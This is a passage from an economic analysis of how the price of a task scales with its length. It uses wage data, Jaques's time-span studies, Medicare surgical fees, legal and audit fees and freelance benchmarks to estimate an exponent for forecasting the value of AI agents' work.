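| Auditor | 100 hours | $7,500 | $75 |

β is exactly 1 for the bookkeeper and exactly 1 for the auditor. But a regression on all four tasks, which ignores who did them, gives a β of 1.20. Comparing only the average bookkeeping task with the average audit gives 1.40.

Denning, Jacob and colleagues (2019), in *The Return to Hours Worked Within and Across Occupations*, found the same pattern in 2016 survey data on the weekly hours of American employees aged 25 to 55. Among people in the same occupation, working 10% more hours went with about 1% lower hourly pay. Across occupations, 10% longer average hours went with about 20% higher hourly pay. This means that earnings rose roughly with hours to the power of 0.9 within occupations and 3 across them. The kind of work people do in each occupation explains part of the gap,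 since the 20% fell to about 12% when the researchers allowed for it.

The 0.9 is probably too low, because people misremember their hours, which makes hourly pay seem to fall as hours rise. In another survey, Denning and colleagues reduced this problem by using a second report of the same person's hours. Depending on which report they used, 10% more hours went with either no change in hourly pay or a 1.5% increase, so the exponent was between 1 and 1.15.

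Bick and colleagues also estimated how a man's pay would change if he changed his own hours. They used a model in which men differ in productivity and in how much they want to work, and fitted it to men aged 50 to 54. In the model, a man who went from 40 hours a week to 50 would earn almost 20% less per hour, so his weekly pay would hardly change. In the survey, men who work 50 hours earn more per hour than men who work 40. The model explains this premium by the tendency of more productive men to choose longer weeks. Their higher productivity more than offsets the lower hourly pay that comes with longer hours.

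That penalty depends on the model being right, and it is based only on current pay. Bick and colleagues also found that men who reported long hours tended to get larger raises in later years, so part of the reward for a long week may come later, through a promotion.

Autor and Handel give a more general reason to distrust simple wage comparisons. People choose jobs that reward what they are good at, and a job is a bundle of tasks that an employer can't buy separately. If physical work makes people more productive in every occupation, but most of all in occupations where analysis earns little, a comparison of all workers could show that physical work lowers pay even though it raises pay within each occupation. The way people sort into jobs can also hide a premium for long tasks, for instance if well-paid specialists mostly do short consultations.

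A forecaster should use the estimate of β that includes the skill premium only if AI agents gain skill as well as the ability to work for longer. If agents progress from one-hour to 100-hour bookkeeping jobs, they replace labour that costs $30 an hour throughout, so β is 1. If they progress from one-hour bookkeeping jobs to 100-hour audits, the cost of the labour they replace rises from $30 to $7,500 per task. That is 250 times as much for a task 100 times as long, so β is 1.20.

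### What β the wage data allow

For people doing the same kind of work, the best guess from wage data is a β of about 1. The hours studies estimate an exponent on earnings of about 0.9 to 1.15 within occupations, but that exponent is for weekly hours and is only weak evidence about the one for tasks. The model by Bick and colleagues implies a much lower exponent above 40 hours a week, but that penalty is for working long weeks and needn't apply to a long task spread over normal ones.

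Across the whole labour market β is probably above 1, because complex work pays more and probably takes longer. How far above 1 depends on how much longer the tasks in complex occupations are, which none of these researchers measured. The table shows the β that would follow from the two pay gaps that Caines and colleagues found for 2005, if length rose steadily with complexity:

| Tasks in the most complex occupations are | β if those occupations pay twice as much | β if they pay 50% more |
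|---|---|---|
| 10 times as long | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 100 times as long | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 times as long | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The wage data are therefore compatible with a β between 1.05 and 1.3, and most or all of the excess over 1 could be pay for skill. If complexity and length are only loosely related, long tasks would often be simple, and β would be closer to 1 than the table implies.

The table's pay gaps may also be too small for estimating replacement cost, because they compare people with similar education, and an employer who hires someone for a complex task has to pay for the education too. Before any adjustment for education, men in the most complex third of occupations earned about 80% more per hour than other men in 2005. The gap between the two ends of the scale would be even larger, since both of these groups are broad.

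The age of the data adds more uncertainty. The premium for complexity grew a great deal between 1980 and 2005, so there is little reason to assume it has stayed the same since, and AI could raise or lower it. Caines and colleagues based their main estimates on men. So did Bick and colleagues, who, like Denning and colleagues, left out the self-employed, the people most likely to set a price for each job.

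The biggest weakness of wage data is that employers rarely pay by the task. A salaried programmer earns the same hourly rate for a five-minute fix and a five-week project. Wage data would therefore give a β of 1 for that programmer even if the employer would pay twice as much per hour for the project.

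## Pay and the length of the assignments a job carries

Only one research tradition has related pay directly to the length of the tasks in a job. It began with Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst who worked with the Glacier Metal Company in London from 1948 to 1965. Glacier had recurring disputes over pay differences, and its job evaluation scheme, which scored each job on several factors, tended to fail when a dispute became serious. Jaques wanted a single measure instead and chose the time-span of discretion, the length of the longest task that a person in the job must carry out on their own judgment. He then asked people in private what pay would be fair for their work, and called the answer felt-fair pay.

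### How to measure a time-span

*Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) tested the method in several industrial plants around San Francisco, with US Navy funding. It illustrates the idea behind the method with a foreman who sends a new worker to buy a wrench. The foreman can specify the size, price and shop, and can easily check all three afterwards. The worker has to judge whatever the foreman can't specify, and poor judgment takes longer to show. Jaques reasoned that a job carries more responsibility the longer a person's judgment goes unchecked.

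The measurement has four steps:

1. An analyst gets the manager to list the tasks in the job. "Selling our product" doesn't count, because it has no end point. Training a stated number of new operators this year to a set standard does.
2. The manager says when each task should be finished. The target date counts, not the actual one.
3. If the worker does one task at a time in an order the manager sets, the time-span is the length of the longest task. If the worker juggles several, the analyst picks out the tasks due later than everything before them and takes the longest of those.
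4. The analyst asks the worker, in confidence, what pay would be fair.

When a job has no target dates, the analyst has to work out how long slightly poor work would go unnoticed. Jaques's example is a clerk who checks invoices. The manager can't at first say how many the clerk should check in a day, but eventually settles on 30 to 35. A clerk who checks only 28 or 29 will be 10 to 20 invoices behind after two weeks, and the manager might need another two weeks to be sure that something is wrong. The clerk's time-span is therefore about four weeks, even though checking a single invoice takes between a few seconds and an hour or so.

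### The pay schedule

Craddock and Koplowitz (2005), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, two followers of Jaques, give the schedule of fair pay as multiples of the pay for a job with a 12-month time-span. The last column below works out how much fair pay rises each time the time-span doubles:

| Time-span | Fair pay | Rise per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.31 | |
| 3 months | 0.55 | 9% |
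| 12 months | 1 | 35% |
| 2 years | 2 | 100% |
| 5 years | 4 | 69% |
| 10 years | 8 | 100% |
| 20 years | 16 | 100% |
| 50 years | 32 | 69% |

Over the whole schedule, fair pay rises by about 39% each time the time-span doubles. If pay were proportional to time-span, it would rise by 100%, as it does for some of the spans above a year. Below a year, it rises far more slowly. After 12 months, pay doubles at each row, but the increase per doubling of time-span switches between 100% and 69% because the time-spans are unevenly spaced. The regular doubling from row to row looks more like a rule of thumb than a set of measurements.

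People are paid salaries for their time, so if β were 1, people on long tasks would earn the same salary as people on short ones. To compare pay with β, suppose, wrongly, that a time-span is the time a person needs to finish one full-time task. A 12-month task would then take four times as long as a three-month task, at 1.8 times the salary, and would cost 7.3 times as much, which gives a β of 1.43. The same reasoning gives about 1.13 for time-spans between a day and three months, and 2 wherever pay doubles when the time-span doubles.

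### Testing the schedule

Richardson (1971), in *Fair Pay and Work*, ran the best-known test, at the Honeywell Corporation. Craddock's *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* (2014) lists the sample as 180 middle managers in engineering, factory and administrative jobs. The correlation between their time-spans and felt-fair pay was 0.86, so time-span accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the pay they thought fair.

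Felt-fair pay is not the same as actual pay. Hunt (1967) interviewed 179 employees and managers in six organizations, and half of them thought that either their pay or their work was inadequate. Estimating replacement cost requires data on actual pay. Craddock lists a 1971 Berkeley thesis by Tarold Kvålseth, who found a correlation of 0.96 between level of work and actual pay, but studied only 29 people, from hourly workers to supervisors.

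Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, studied 152 public employees in two samples and found that level of work predicted actual pay, and that people's views of fair pay were stable over three months. Craddock reports 0.86 for felt-fair pay in this study, but that is a multiple correlation, which measures how well several factors together predict pay. Time-span was the strongest factor and accounted for 35% of the variation, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6 on its own.

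A high correlation also doesn't show how steeply pay rises. Gould studied 37 jobs in four libraries for *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries* and found a correlation of 0.95 between time-span and felt-fair pay. Felt-fair pay rose from about $15,000 at a time-span of two weeks to typically $35,000 at 18 months, or about 18% per doubling of time-span. Interpolating Jaques's schedule gives about 27% per doubling over the same range. The library staff largely agreed on how to rank the jobs, but they wanted smaller pay differences than the schedule gives.

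Carraher and Carraher (2005), in *Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners*, tested a different claim by Jaques, that people are content if they earn between 90% and 120% of what they think they deserve. Among 182 business owners in Finland and 210 in Latvia, those inside this band rated their pay satisfaction at about 4.1 out of 5, and those outside it at about 2.4. This is unsurprising, because people who think they deserve more will usually say they are dissatisfied. Carraher and Carraher didn't measure time-spans, so their result isn't evidence about task length.

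### The trouble with measuring time-spans

Hellriegel and French argued in 1969 that Jaques's concepts are hard to measure, and Carraher and Carraher say this is why few people have applied the theory. Laner and colleagues found in their own trials that equally competent analysts got different time-spans for the same jobs, especially jobs where people do one task at a time. They knew no analyst who would defend even his or her own results for such jobs with complete confidence.

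The method also depends on finding the longest task. Jaques measured a plant manager who had planning and construction projects lasting two, three and five years. Laner and colleagues found that running a plant, which takes up most of such a manager's time, involves no task longer than about a year and a half. An analyst who overlooked the projects would measure a time-span of one and a half years instead of five, and fair pay on the schedule would fall from 4 times the 12-month level to about 1.5 times.

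Laner and colleagues preferred Jaques's original method, in which the analyst also interviewed the worker, reconciled the two accounts and gave a range instead of a single number. Jaques later dropped these steps to save time. Gould interviewed the workers but still couldn't get a time-span for four of the 17 librarians in professional posts.

The evidence is weakest for hourly workers. Glacier's own wage earners refused to let time-span replace collective bargaining or job evaluation, even as a trial. Laner and colleagues think these workers also expected pay for physical effort, qualifications and experience. But Laner and colleagues considered time-span a valuable tool for comparing jobs above that level, where it had no serious alternative.

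### The British re-examination

*Felt fair pay* (1976), the UK Department of Employment's first research paper, is about Jaques's theory. The paper probably draws on work by Cameron from the same period, which Craddock summarizes. Cameron reanalyzed data that Krimpas had collected from 125 jobs in several British organizations. Krimpas had fitted a curve and reported a correlation of 0.84, but Cameron fitted a straight line and got 0.59. Craddock suspects that Cameron counted 109 of the jobs twice. In 1990 Theocarakis analyzed Krimpas's data again and got 0.97. These estimates vary too much between analysts to be a firm basis for a pay schedule.

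Cameron also measured 185 employees below managerial level in eight firms, and found a correlation of only 0.32. Craddock replies that correlations always shrink when everyone in the sample has a similar job. That is partly right. On the schedule, fair pay for a three-month time-span is less than twice that for a one-day time-span, so differences of opinion can hide the pattern. Among 167 keypunch operators with the same job title, opinions of fair pay typically differed from the average by about 13%. But the narrow range of jobs can't be the whole explanation. Laner and colleagues point out that, in data from Jaques's own collaborators, people with equal time-spans disagreed more about fair pay at the bottom of the hierarchy than at the top.

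### Rank, money and friendly researchers

People high in a hierarchy have longer time-spans and earn more, so the pay people consider fair may follow rank rather than time-span. In a 1964 laboratory test by Kuethe and Levenson, the pay that 110 college students thought fair had a correlation of 0.90 with a job's level in the hierarchy.

Craddock's averages of the published correlations are 0.89 between time-span and felt-fair pay, 0.87 between time-span and rank, and 0.915 between rank and felt-fair pay. If all three came from the same people, the correlation between time-span and felt-fair pay among people of equal rank would be about 0.47. Time-span would still matter, but much less than it appears to from the 0.89 correlation. This calculation is rough because the averages come from different groups.

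One critic, Paul Goodman, found almost no link between managers' rank and how far ahead they thought. Gould replied that Goodman had misunderstood time-span and tried to measure it with a single question. Craddock adds that Goodman's correlations rose to 0.75 and 0.91 when Goodman defined rank as Jaques did. These replies defend the theory but make it harder to separate time-span from rank.

Time-span could also be a proxy for the amount of money at stake. Jaques suggested that an employee's pay is a fixed percentage of the resources the employee controls, equal to the interest rate at which the employer borrows. At 5%, someone earning $50,000 would control $1 million. Grossman therefore proposed measuring these resources directly in dollars. If the money at stake explains why jobs with longer assignments pay more, a long assignment with little at stake wouldn't earn a premium.

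Many of the supporting studies come from people close to Jaques. Heinemann published the London edition of Richardson's book, *Fair pay and work* (1971), in the Glacier Project's own series. Craddock and Koplowitz mention more than 100 further studies for companies in 25 countries, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. Craddock answers that much of the research took place elsewhere, and that ten of the thirteen doctoral theses from the 1960s were American. In one of the American theses, Atchison found a correlation of 0.90 among 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians at two US Navy research sites.

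### A salary is not the price of one assignment

Even a perfect correlation between time-span and pay wouldn't be enough to estimate β. Time-span is measured in calendar time, during which a person works on many other tasks, and analysts don't record how many hours the longest task takes.

Suppose a plant manager earns $120,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $60 an hour, and has two years to plan and build an extension. The manager spends 300 hours on it and the rest of the time running the plant. The replacement cost of the manager's work on the extension is $18,000, not the $240,000 the manager earns over the two years. A salary spreads any premium for being able to handle a two-year project over every hour of the job, including hours spent on short tasks.

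The schedule is better evidence about what kinds of people earn more than about whether longer tasks are worth more. Employers and workers seem to agree that someone who can work for years without close supervision should earn more per hour than someone whose work needs checking every week. As with the wage data on complex occupations, though, the premium may be for skill or rank.

The steep part of the schedule also lies far beyond the tasks that AI agents now complete. Public models now reach tasks that take a person 27 hours, and a task ten times as long would still take under two months. At those lengths, fair pay rises by only about 9% per doubling of the time-span, so even someone who mistook time-spans for human completion times would get a β of only about 1.13. Analysts also find time-spans of those lengths the hardest to measure.

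## How professional fees change with the size of the job

A manager's salary covers all of their tasks, but surgeons, lawyers and auditors often charge by the job, so their fees are closer than wages to the price of a single task. A fee can still mislead, because it may be based on the job's value to the client, the cost of doing it, or a rule.

### How Medicare prices an operation

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, pays doctors a set fee for each of several thousand services. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, scores each service for the doctor's own work, the cost of running a practice and the cost of malpractice insurance. Leaving out regional adjustments, the fee is:

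fee = (work + practice expense + malpractice insurance) × conversion factor

The conversion factor is $33.40 for most doctors in 2026. Doctors count the work score, the part that pays for their time, in "work relative value units", or work units.

The method grew out of research by William Hsiao. In *Toward developing a relative value scale for medical and surgical services*, Hsiao (1979) treated a service's time and complexity as the most important variables and concluded that Medicare paid too little for office visits compared with surgery. For the *National Study of Resource-Based Relative Value Scales for Physician Services*, Hsiao, Braun and colleagues (1988) surveyed doctors in 18 specialties about the work that went into 409 services, including work before and after the service. They offered the scale as an alternative to paying doctors according to their usual charges, and Medicare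 adopted it in 1992.

*Development of a Model for the Validation of Work Relative Value Units* (Wynn, Burgette and colleagues, 2015) describes the work score for an operation as the sum of scores for preparation, the operation itself, care immediately afterwards and later visits. Each of these scores is time multiplied by intensity, which covers skill, physical effort and stress. If intensity were the same for all medical work, the score would be proportional to time and β would be 1. β can differ from 1 only if intensity changes with the length of the work or if the official times are wrong.

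The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, set up a committee of doctors, the RUC, that recommends the scores to CMS. *Association of Surrogate Objective Measures With Work Relative Value Units* (Ramsey, Ostrowski and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Each specialty's professional society surveys its members about how long a service takes and how hard it is. Because surgeons may overstate their operating times, the committee generally picks the 25th percentile of the reported times.

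The committee also compares services with one another. After a survey of 157 surgeons, it recommended 19.60 work units for hip replacement because a neck operation with that score took the same operating time and was similar in total time and complexity (AMA, 2019). It recommended the same score for knee replacement for the same reason. CMS can reject the committee's advice but usually follows it.

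A work score is a doctors' estimate of cost, and nobody in this process asks how much the operation helps the patient. The score is therefore evidence about replacement cost but provides almost none about the buyer's benefit.

### Two operations compared

Ramsey and colleagues list 43 head and neck procedures with their work units and median operating times, counted from the first cut to the closing of the wound. Removing the tonsils of a patient over 12 took 20 minutes and earned 3.45 work units. Removing a whole thyroid gland took 121 minutes and earned 15.04. CMS lowered most scores by 2.5% for 2026. With that cut and the 2026 conversion factor, the surgeon's work earns:

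| Operation | Operating time | Work units | Payment for work | Payment per operating hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonsillectomy | 20 minutes | 3.36 | $112 | $337 |
| Total thyroidectomy | 121 minutes | 14.66 | $490 | $243 |

The thyroid operation takes 6.05 times as long and pays 4.36 times as much, so β = log 4.36 / log 6.05, or about 0.82.

Haeuser and colleagues (2022), in *Are Work Relative Value Units Correlated With Operative Duration*, analyzed nearly two million patients who had one of 15 common operations. Removing an appendix took 51 minutes on average and earned 9.62 work units, while removing all or part of a pancreas took 325 minutes and earned 43.50. Comparing these two operations again gives a β of about 0.82.

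Operating time is only part of the job, though. The fee for major surgery also covers preparation and up to 90 days of follow-up. Across the roughly 3,000 procedures that Wynn and colleagues examined, later visits made up 41% of the work score on average. The human completion time should include all of these hours, and β is very sensitive to them:

| Other work for the tonsillectomy | Other work for the thyroidectomy | β |
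|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.80 |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 1.11 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 0.98 |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 0.82 |

If a tonsillectomy involves one hour of work outside the operating room, β is above 1 whenever a thyroidectomy involves less than about 3.8 hours of such work. Ramsey and colleagues know of no database that accurately records the time for every part of the job. Haeuser and colleagues cite evidence that surgeons see patients after operations less often than Medicare assumes, so we can't use the official hours to determine whether β is above 1 either.

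### Short and long operations

Surgeons often complain that Medicare underpays long operations. Several groups have tested this by dividing work units by operating time, mostly with hospital records that the American College of Surgeons collects:

| Operations compared | Work units per hour, shorter | Work units per hour, longer |
|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic injuries, shorter and longer halves | 9.6 | 7.1 |
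| Children's urology, under and over 79 minutes | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Broken thigh bone, first repair and later repair with a bone graft | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| Appendectomy and pancreatectomy | 11.3 | 8.0 |

In *Are Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons Adequately Compensated for Longer Procedures?*, Simcox, Becker and colleagues (2021) compared 63 types of operation in 107,171 cases and calculated that a surgeon's hourly pay falls by about $65 for each extra hour an operation lasts. *Relative value units do not adequately account for operative time*, which covers 45 types of operation on 25,432 children, reports that surgeons are credited with 4.2 fewer work units per hour for each extra hour.

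The thigh bone comparison is the most extreme. In *Are Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons Being Adequately Compensated for Treating Nonunions*, a first repair took 97 minutes and earned 19.70 work units. A repeat operation with a graft, done when the bone had failed to heal, took 165 minutes and earned 18.88. Total pay fell slightly as the job got longer, which gives a β just below zero. In an open market, surgeons would refuse the second operation unless it paid more, but CMS sets the price, so the low pay can last. Haeuser and colleagues mention the worry that surgeons will respond by doing many simple operations and fewer long ones.

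Haeuser and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Medicare's scores are fair for common operations, because work units and operating time had a rank correlation of 0.81. As with time-spans, a high correlation doesn't show how steeply pay rises. The rank correlation would be 1 even if β were 0.5, as long as every longer operation earned more. UroToday's *Is the Relative Value of Operative Time Equal across Surgical Specialties?* (2019) reports that operating time accounted for 85% of the variation in work units across more than 876,000 cases, but that figure has the same limitation. The analysts also fitted straight lines relating work units to operating time, and the line for heart surgery starts at 18 work units at zero minutes. A fixed amount like that makes short operations pay more per hour, as start-up costs do.

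The 43 procedures that Ramsey and colleagues list allow a better test. A regression that predicts the logarithm of work units from the logarithm of minutes gives a β of 0.78. Predicting minutes from units instead implies a β of 1.19. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, so we can't tell from these data whether longer operations pay more or less per operating hour. Two jaw operations lower the first estimate because they take about six hours each and earn only 10 and 13 work units. Without them, it is 0.91.

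Some of the apparent penalty for long operations may come from errors in the official times. Wynn and colleagues found that the official operating time was longer than their estimate from outside data for 83% of procedures. The gap averaged 20% for operations outside hospitals with anaesthesia, which tend to be short, and only 6% for operations on hospital inpatients. Suppose the official times are 20 minutes for the first kind and 200 for the second, and work units are exactly proportional to official time. Using the estimated times instead then gives a β of 0.93.

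Wynn and colleagues also predicted what the work scores should be from 16 characteristics of each procedure, such as the death rate and the surgeon's years of training. In one version of their model, the predicted scores were 14.6% higher than Medicare's for operations of up to 30 minutes and 2.7% lower for operations of more than two hours, the opposite of the pattern surgeons had complained about. If CMS had adopted those scores, β between a 20-minute and a 200-minute operation would have fallen by about 0.07. This result depends on the assumption that surgeons who finish faster than the official time are working more intensely. Without that assumption, the average predicted score was 10% below Medicare's.

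The type of surgery affects hourly pay at least as much as length does. In an analysis of 901,917 operations reported by Physician's Weekly, orthopaedic surgeons earned a median of 14.3 work units per hour and ear, nose and throat surgeons earned 9. Specialties that overstated their operating times more tended to earn more per hour. General surgeons overstated theirs by a median of 26 minutes. Comparing short operations in one specialty with long ones in another could therefore give almost any β.

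Medicare is also inconsistent about paying for risk. Simcox and colleagues found that orthopaedic operations with more complications earned more per minute. In children's urology, the operations with more complications earned 9.0 work units per hour, against 14.6 for the rest. O-ring theory and Rosen's theory predict higher pay where mistakes do more damage, but a committee that starts from how long a job takes won't reliably produce that result.

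Hsiao's original complaint about office visits no longer seems to hold for work units. *Is Physician Work in Procedure and Test Codes More Highly Valued* compares 87 types of visit with 6,435 procedures and tests and finds no significant difference in work units after adjusting for time. This makes it less likely that doctors who do long procedures earn more simply because Medicare favours procedures over visits, though it isn't an estimate of β.

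### Why the scores change

CMS called its 2.5% cut an efficiency adjustment. According to the AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025), the cut applies to both the work units and the official operating times of 91% of services, and CMS plans a new adjustment every three years. Office visits and other services that doctors bill by time are exempt. KZA's *CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) -2.5% Efficiency Adjustment* quotes CMS's reasoning that "some services are likely to become more efficient over time", for example through better technology.

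Surgeons dispute this. Murphy and Mujumdar (2026), in *How Will the 2026 MPFS Affect Your Practice?*, cite research that found operating times have risen by more than 3% since 2019. Christopher Childers, who led that research, said in UW Medicine's *Surgeries getting longer as cases grow more complex* that there was no evidence that operations had become shorter over five years. If Childers is right, surgeons now earn about 5% fewer work units per operating hour than in 2019.

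The cut changes β very little. It lowers pay for short and long operations by the same proportion, so β among operations does not change. β falls slightly between short visits, which are exempt from the cut, and longer operations. If an operation takes ten times as long as a visit, one cut lowers β by 0.011, and ten cuts of the same size over 30 years would lower it by 0.11.

Knee replacement had a much larger revision. Its score fell from 19.60 to 19.11 work units in 2026. The committee then recommended 16.70, according to the American Association of Hip and Knee Surgeons' summary of the proposals for 2027 (AAHKS, 2026). The committee had cut ten minutes from the official operating time, removed two hospital visits and halved the work of discharging the patient. CMS proposed a further cut, to 15.94. A patient who goes home earlier with the same new knee benefits at least as much as before,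 but the surgeon's fee would fall because the job takes less time.

A fee can also change for reasons unrelated to the doctor's work. Medicare's payment for cataract surgery fell by 11% in 2026, from $521.75 to $462.94, according to the American Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgery. The payment for the surgeon's work rose by about $2, because a higher conversion factor more than offset the cut in work units. The rest of the fee fell because CMS changed its formula for office costs. An estimate of β from total fees would pick up this change even though the operations took as long as before.

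Medicare's conversion factor will fall to $32.63 in 2027, according to *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026). *Medicare Physician Payments* (KFF, 2026) attributes most of the drop to the end of a one-year increase that Congress passed. The drop lowers a, the price of a one-hour task, but does not change β.

### Lawyers who bill by the hour

A lawyer who charges a fixed hourly rate has a β of 1 by construction, but a law firm's β can differ from 1 because the firm chooses who does the work.

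Suppose partners charge $800 an hour and associates, the junior lawyers, charge $400. A partner and an associate split a ten-hour contract review equally, and the client pays $6,000, or $600 an hour. A 1,000-hour lawsuit includes a lot of document reading, so associates do 800 of the hours and the client pays $480,000, or $480 an hour. Between these two jobs, β is about 0.95. If the lawsuit threatens the client's whole business, the client may insist on the firm's best people, who charge $1,200 as partners and $600 as associates. With the same split of hours, the lawsuit then costs $720,000 and β is about 1.04.

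Delegation therefore lowers β and high stakes raise it, but neither effect is a premium for length as such.

Hourly bills also record the hours lawyers worked, which can exceed the hours a competent person needs. If the firm spends ten hours on the ten-hour review but 1,500 hours on a lawsuit that needed 1,000, and bills every hour at the same rate, β for human completion time is about 1.09. The client may not notice the extra hours, because it is harder to judge how long a big lawsuit should take than how long a contract review should.

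The client's benefit affects an hourly bill only indirectly, through the higher rates of lawyers whose clients have more to lose.

### Class actions

Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings come much closer to charging for results. The best records come from class actions, in which lawyers sue on behalf of a large group of people, such as everyone who bought a company's shares in a certain year. The members of the group rarely negotiate the fee, so a judge awards it when approving the settlement.

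The two main ways judges set lawyers' fees are as a percentage of the settlement and by the lodestar, which is a reasonable number of hours multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. Judges can then apply a multiplier to the lodestar, for instance to reward lawyers for the risk of losing. If lawyers spent 5,000 hours at $500 an hour, the lodestar is $2.5 million. With a multiplier of 2, the fee is $5 million, the same as 25% of a $20 million settlement.

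At a fixed hourly rate and without a multiplier, the lodestar gives a β of 1. But judges seem to give more weight to the result than to the hours. In *Attorney Fees in Class Action Settlements*, Eisenberg and Miller (2004) studied cases from 1993 to 2002 and found that the clients' recovery was by far the most important determinant of the fee. Even when judges calculated a lodestar, the recovery usually explained the fees better than the lodestar did. Eisenberg and Miller later added cases up to 2008, nearly doubling their data, and found the same relationship.

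Fees don't rise in proportion to the recovery, though. Fitzpatrick (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards*, collected all 688 class-action settlements that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. The lawyers got about $5 billion of the nearly $33 billion total, or 15%. When judges awarded a percentage of the settlement, the average was around 25%. That average is higher because the percentage falls steeply as settlements get larger, and a few very large settlements account for much of the money.

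The falling percentage doesn't imply a β below 1, because the size of a settlement is not the length of the job. Suppose lawyers spend 4,000 hours on a $10 million settlement and receive 25%, which is $2.5 million or $625 an hour. On a $200 million settlement they receive 15%, or $30 million. The fee is 12 times as large for a settlement 20 times as large, and β depends on the hours:

| Hours on the $200 million case | Fee per hour | β |
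|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (5 times as many) | $1,500 | 1.54 |
| 48,000 (12 times as many) | $625 | 1.00 |
| 80,000 (20 times as many) | $375 | 0.83 |

The middle row is the break-even point. It seems unlikely that a case worth 20 times as much needs 12 times the work, since the lawyers have to prove the same kind of wrongdoing in either case, so β is probably above 1 for class actions. That is a guess about hours, though, and the recorded hours may be unreliable. Choi, Erickson and Pritchard (2019) studied 1,719 federal securities cases from 2005 to 2016 and drew a conclusion about "make work", hours that lawyers add without much need. Lawyers who expect a large award have a reason to record enough hours to justify it. If they do, their fee per recorded hour is lower than their fee per necessary hour, and the estimate of β is too low.

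A list of settlements leaves out the failed cases, so part of any premium it shows is payment for the risk of losing. Fitzpatrick found that cases that took longer to settle brought a higher fee percentage. This is consistent with a premium for risk and delay, but it could also be a reward for extra work.

Unlike Medicare's fees, class-action fees depend on the value to the client, but the lawyers receive a small share of that value. Fitzpatrick's *Do class action lawyers make too little?* puts their overall share at 15%, well below the usual share for lawyers who represent one person. The percentage falls as settlements grow, partly because a judge who awarded 25% of a billion-dollar settlement would be giving the lawyers $250 million of the class members' money. This decline comes from judges' sense of fairness as much as from any market for lawyers.

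### Auditors

An audit is an independent check of a company's accounts. The client and the audit firm negotiate the fee, without a committee or judge. In *Audit Fees*, Hay, Knechel and Wong (2006) combine the results of many earlier studies and confirm that fees rise with the size of the client. The client's total assets explain about 70% of the variation in fees. Other factors, such as whether the client is making a loss, matter only in some periods or countries.

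An auditor tests samples of a company's transactions, so a company with 100 times the assets doesn't need 100 times the work. Suppose the audit of a company with $10 million in assets takes 200 hours and costs $30,000, and the audit of a company with $1 billion takes 2,000 hours and costs $330,000. The fee rises 11-fold while hours rise tenfold, so β is 1.04. If we use assets instead of hours, the exponent is only 0.52. The larger audit pays slightly more per hour ($165 rather than $150), but someone who used assets to measure the length of the job would conclude that it pays far less.

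Estimating β properly requires audit hours, which audit firms rarely disclose, so researchers often use the fee as a stand-in for the cost of the audit. That is reasonable for comparing firms' costs, but it can't show whether pay per hour changes with the length of the audit, because it relies on fees and costs moving together.

Audit firms do know their own hours. In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, Bell, Knechel and Willingham, one of whom worked for the audit firm KPMG, studied which client characteristics affect the total work on an audit. They built on work by O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein, who had also examined how these characteristics affect the mix of senior and junior staff.

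The mix of partners and other staff can affect β as it does in a law firm. If partners cost $400 an hour and other staff cost $120, an audit with 10% partner time costs $148 an hour and one with 5% costs $134. If the second audit takes ten times as long, β is about 0.96. A difficult client would have the opposite effect, since the firm would assign more experienced people.

An audit fee mainly reflects the auditor's costs, plus something for the risk that investors will sue over a mistake. It is a poor measure of the client's benefit. A company that needs an audit to stay on the stock exchange would pay much more than the going rate rather than lose its listing, but it doesn't have to, because other firms will do the audit for a price close to their costs.

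### Consultants

Consulting firms rarely publish their fees or hours, so the arguments here rest on how consultants charge. Charging by the day gives a β of 1, as charging by the hour does for lawyers. A consultant who quotes a fixed price bears the risk that the project takes longer than planned, and is likely to ask for more per hour on long projects because they can overrun by more.

Charging a share of the savings can give a much higher β than charging by the hour. Suppose a consultant who charges $300 an hour can reorganize a small company's warehouse in 400 hours, which saves the company $200,000. Reorganizing a large company's warehouses takes 2,000 hours and saves $20 million. By the hour, the jobs cost $120,000 and $600,000, so β is 1. At 5% of the savings, they would cost $10,000 and $1 million, and β would be about 2.9.

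The consultant would never accept $10,000 for 400 hours, though. The small client would pay by the hour, and the large one might pay by results, as some AI firms' customers now do. The fees would then be $120,000 for 400 hours and $1 million for 2,000, which gives a β of about 1.3. β is above 1 here because the large client had more to gain and the consultant estimated how much before choosing how to charge. If the 2,000-hour job had saved only $5 million, 5% of the savings would have been $250,000, so the consultant would have charged by the hour and β would have been 1 again.

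## Prices and completion times of freelance and benchmark tasks

Consultants and auditors rarely publish their hours, so we can't estimate β precisely from their fees. Freelancers sell single tasks, and many know roughly how long each one took. Researchers have gathered thousands of priced freelance and office tasks to build benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. A few hundred of these tasks come with the hours people spent on them, which is enough to estimate β directly but roughly.

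### How to estimate β

Taking logarithms turns V = a × t^β into the equation of a straight line:

log V = log a + β × log t

β is the slope of the line that best predicts log price from log hours. The slope is the same in any base, so it is easiest to count doublings. Take four invented freelance jobs:

| Job | Hours | Price | Doublings of hours above 1 | Doublings of price above $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
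| Logo | 1 | $20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract review | 4 | $320 | 2 | 4 |
| Data entry | 16 | $80 | 4 | 2 |
| Website | 64 | $1,280 | 6 | 6 |

1. Both columns of doublings average 3.
2. Subtracting 3 leaves −3, −1, 1 and 3 for hours, and −3, 1, −1 and 3 for price.
3. Multiplying each pair and adding gives 9 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 16.
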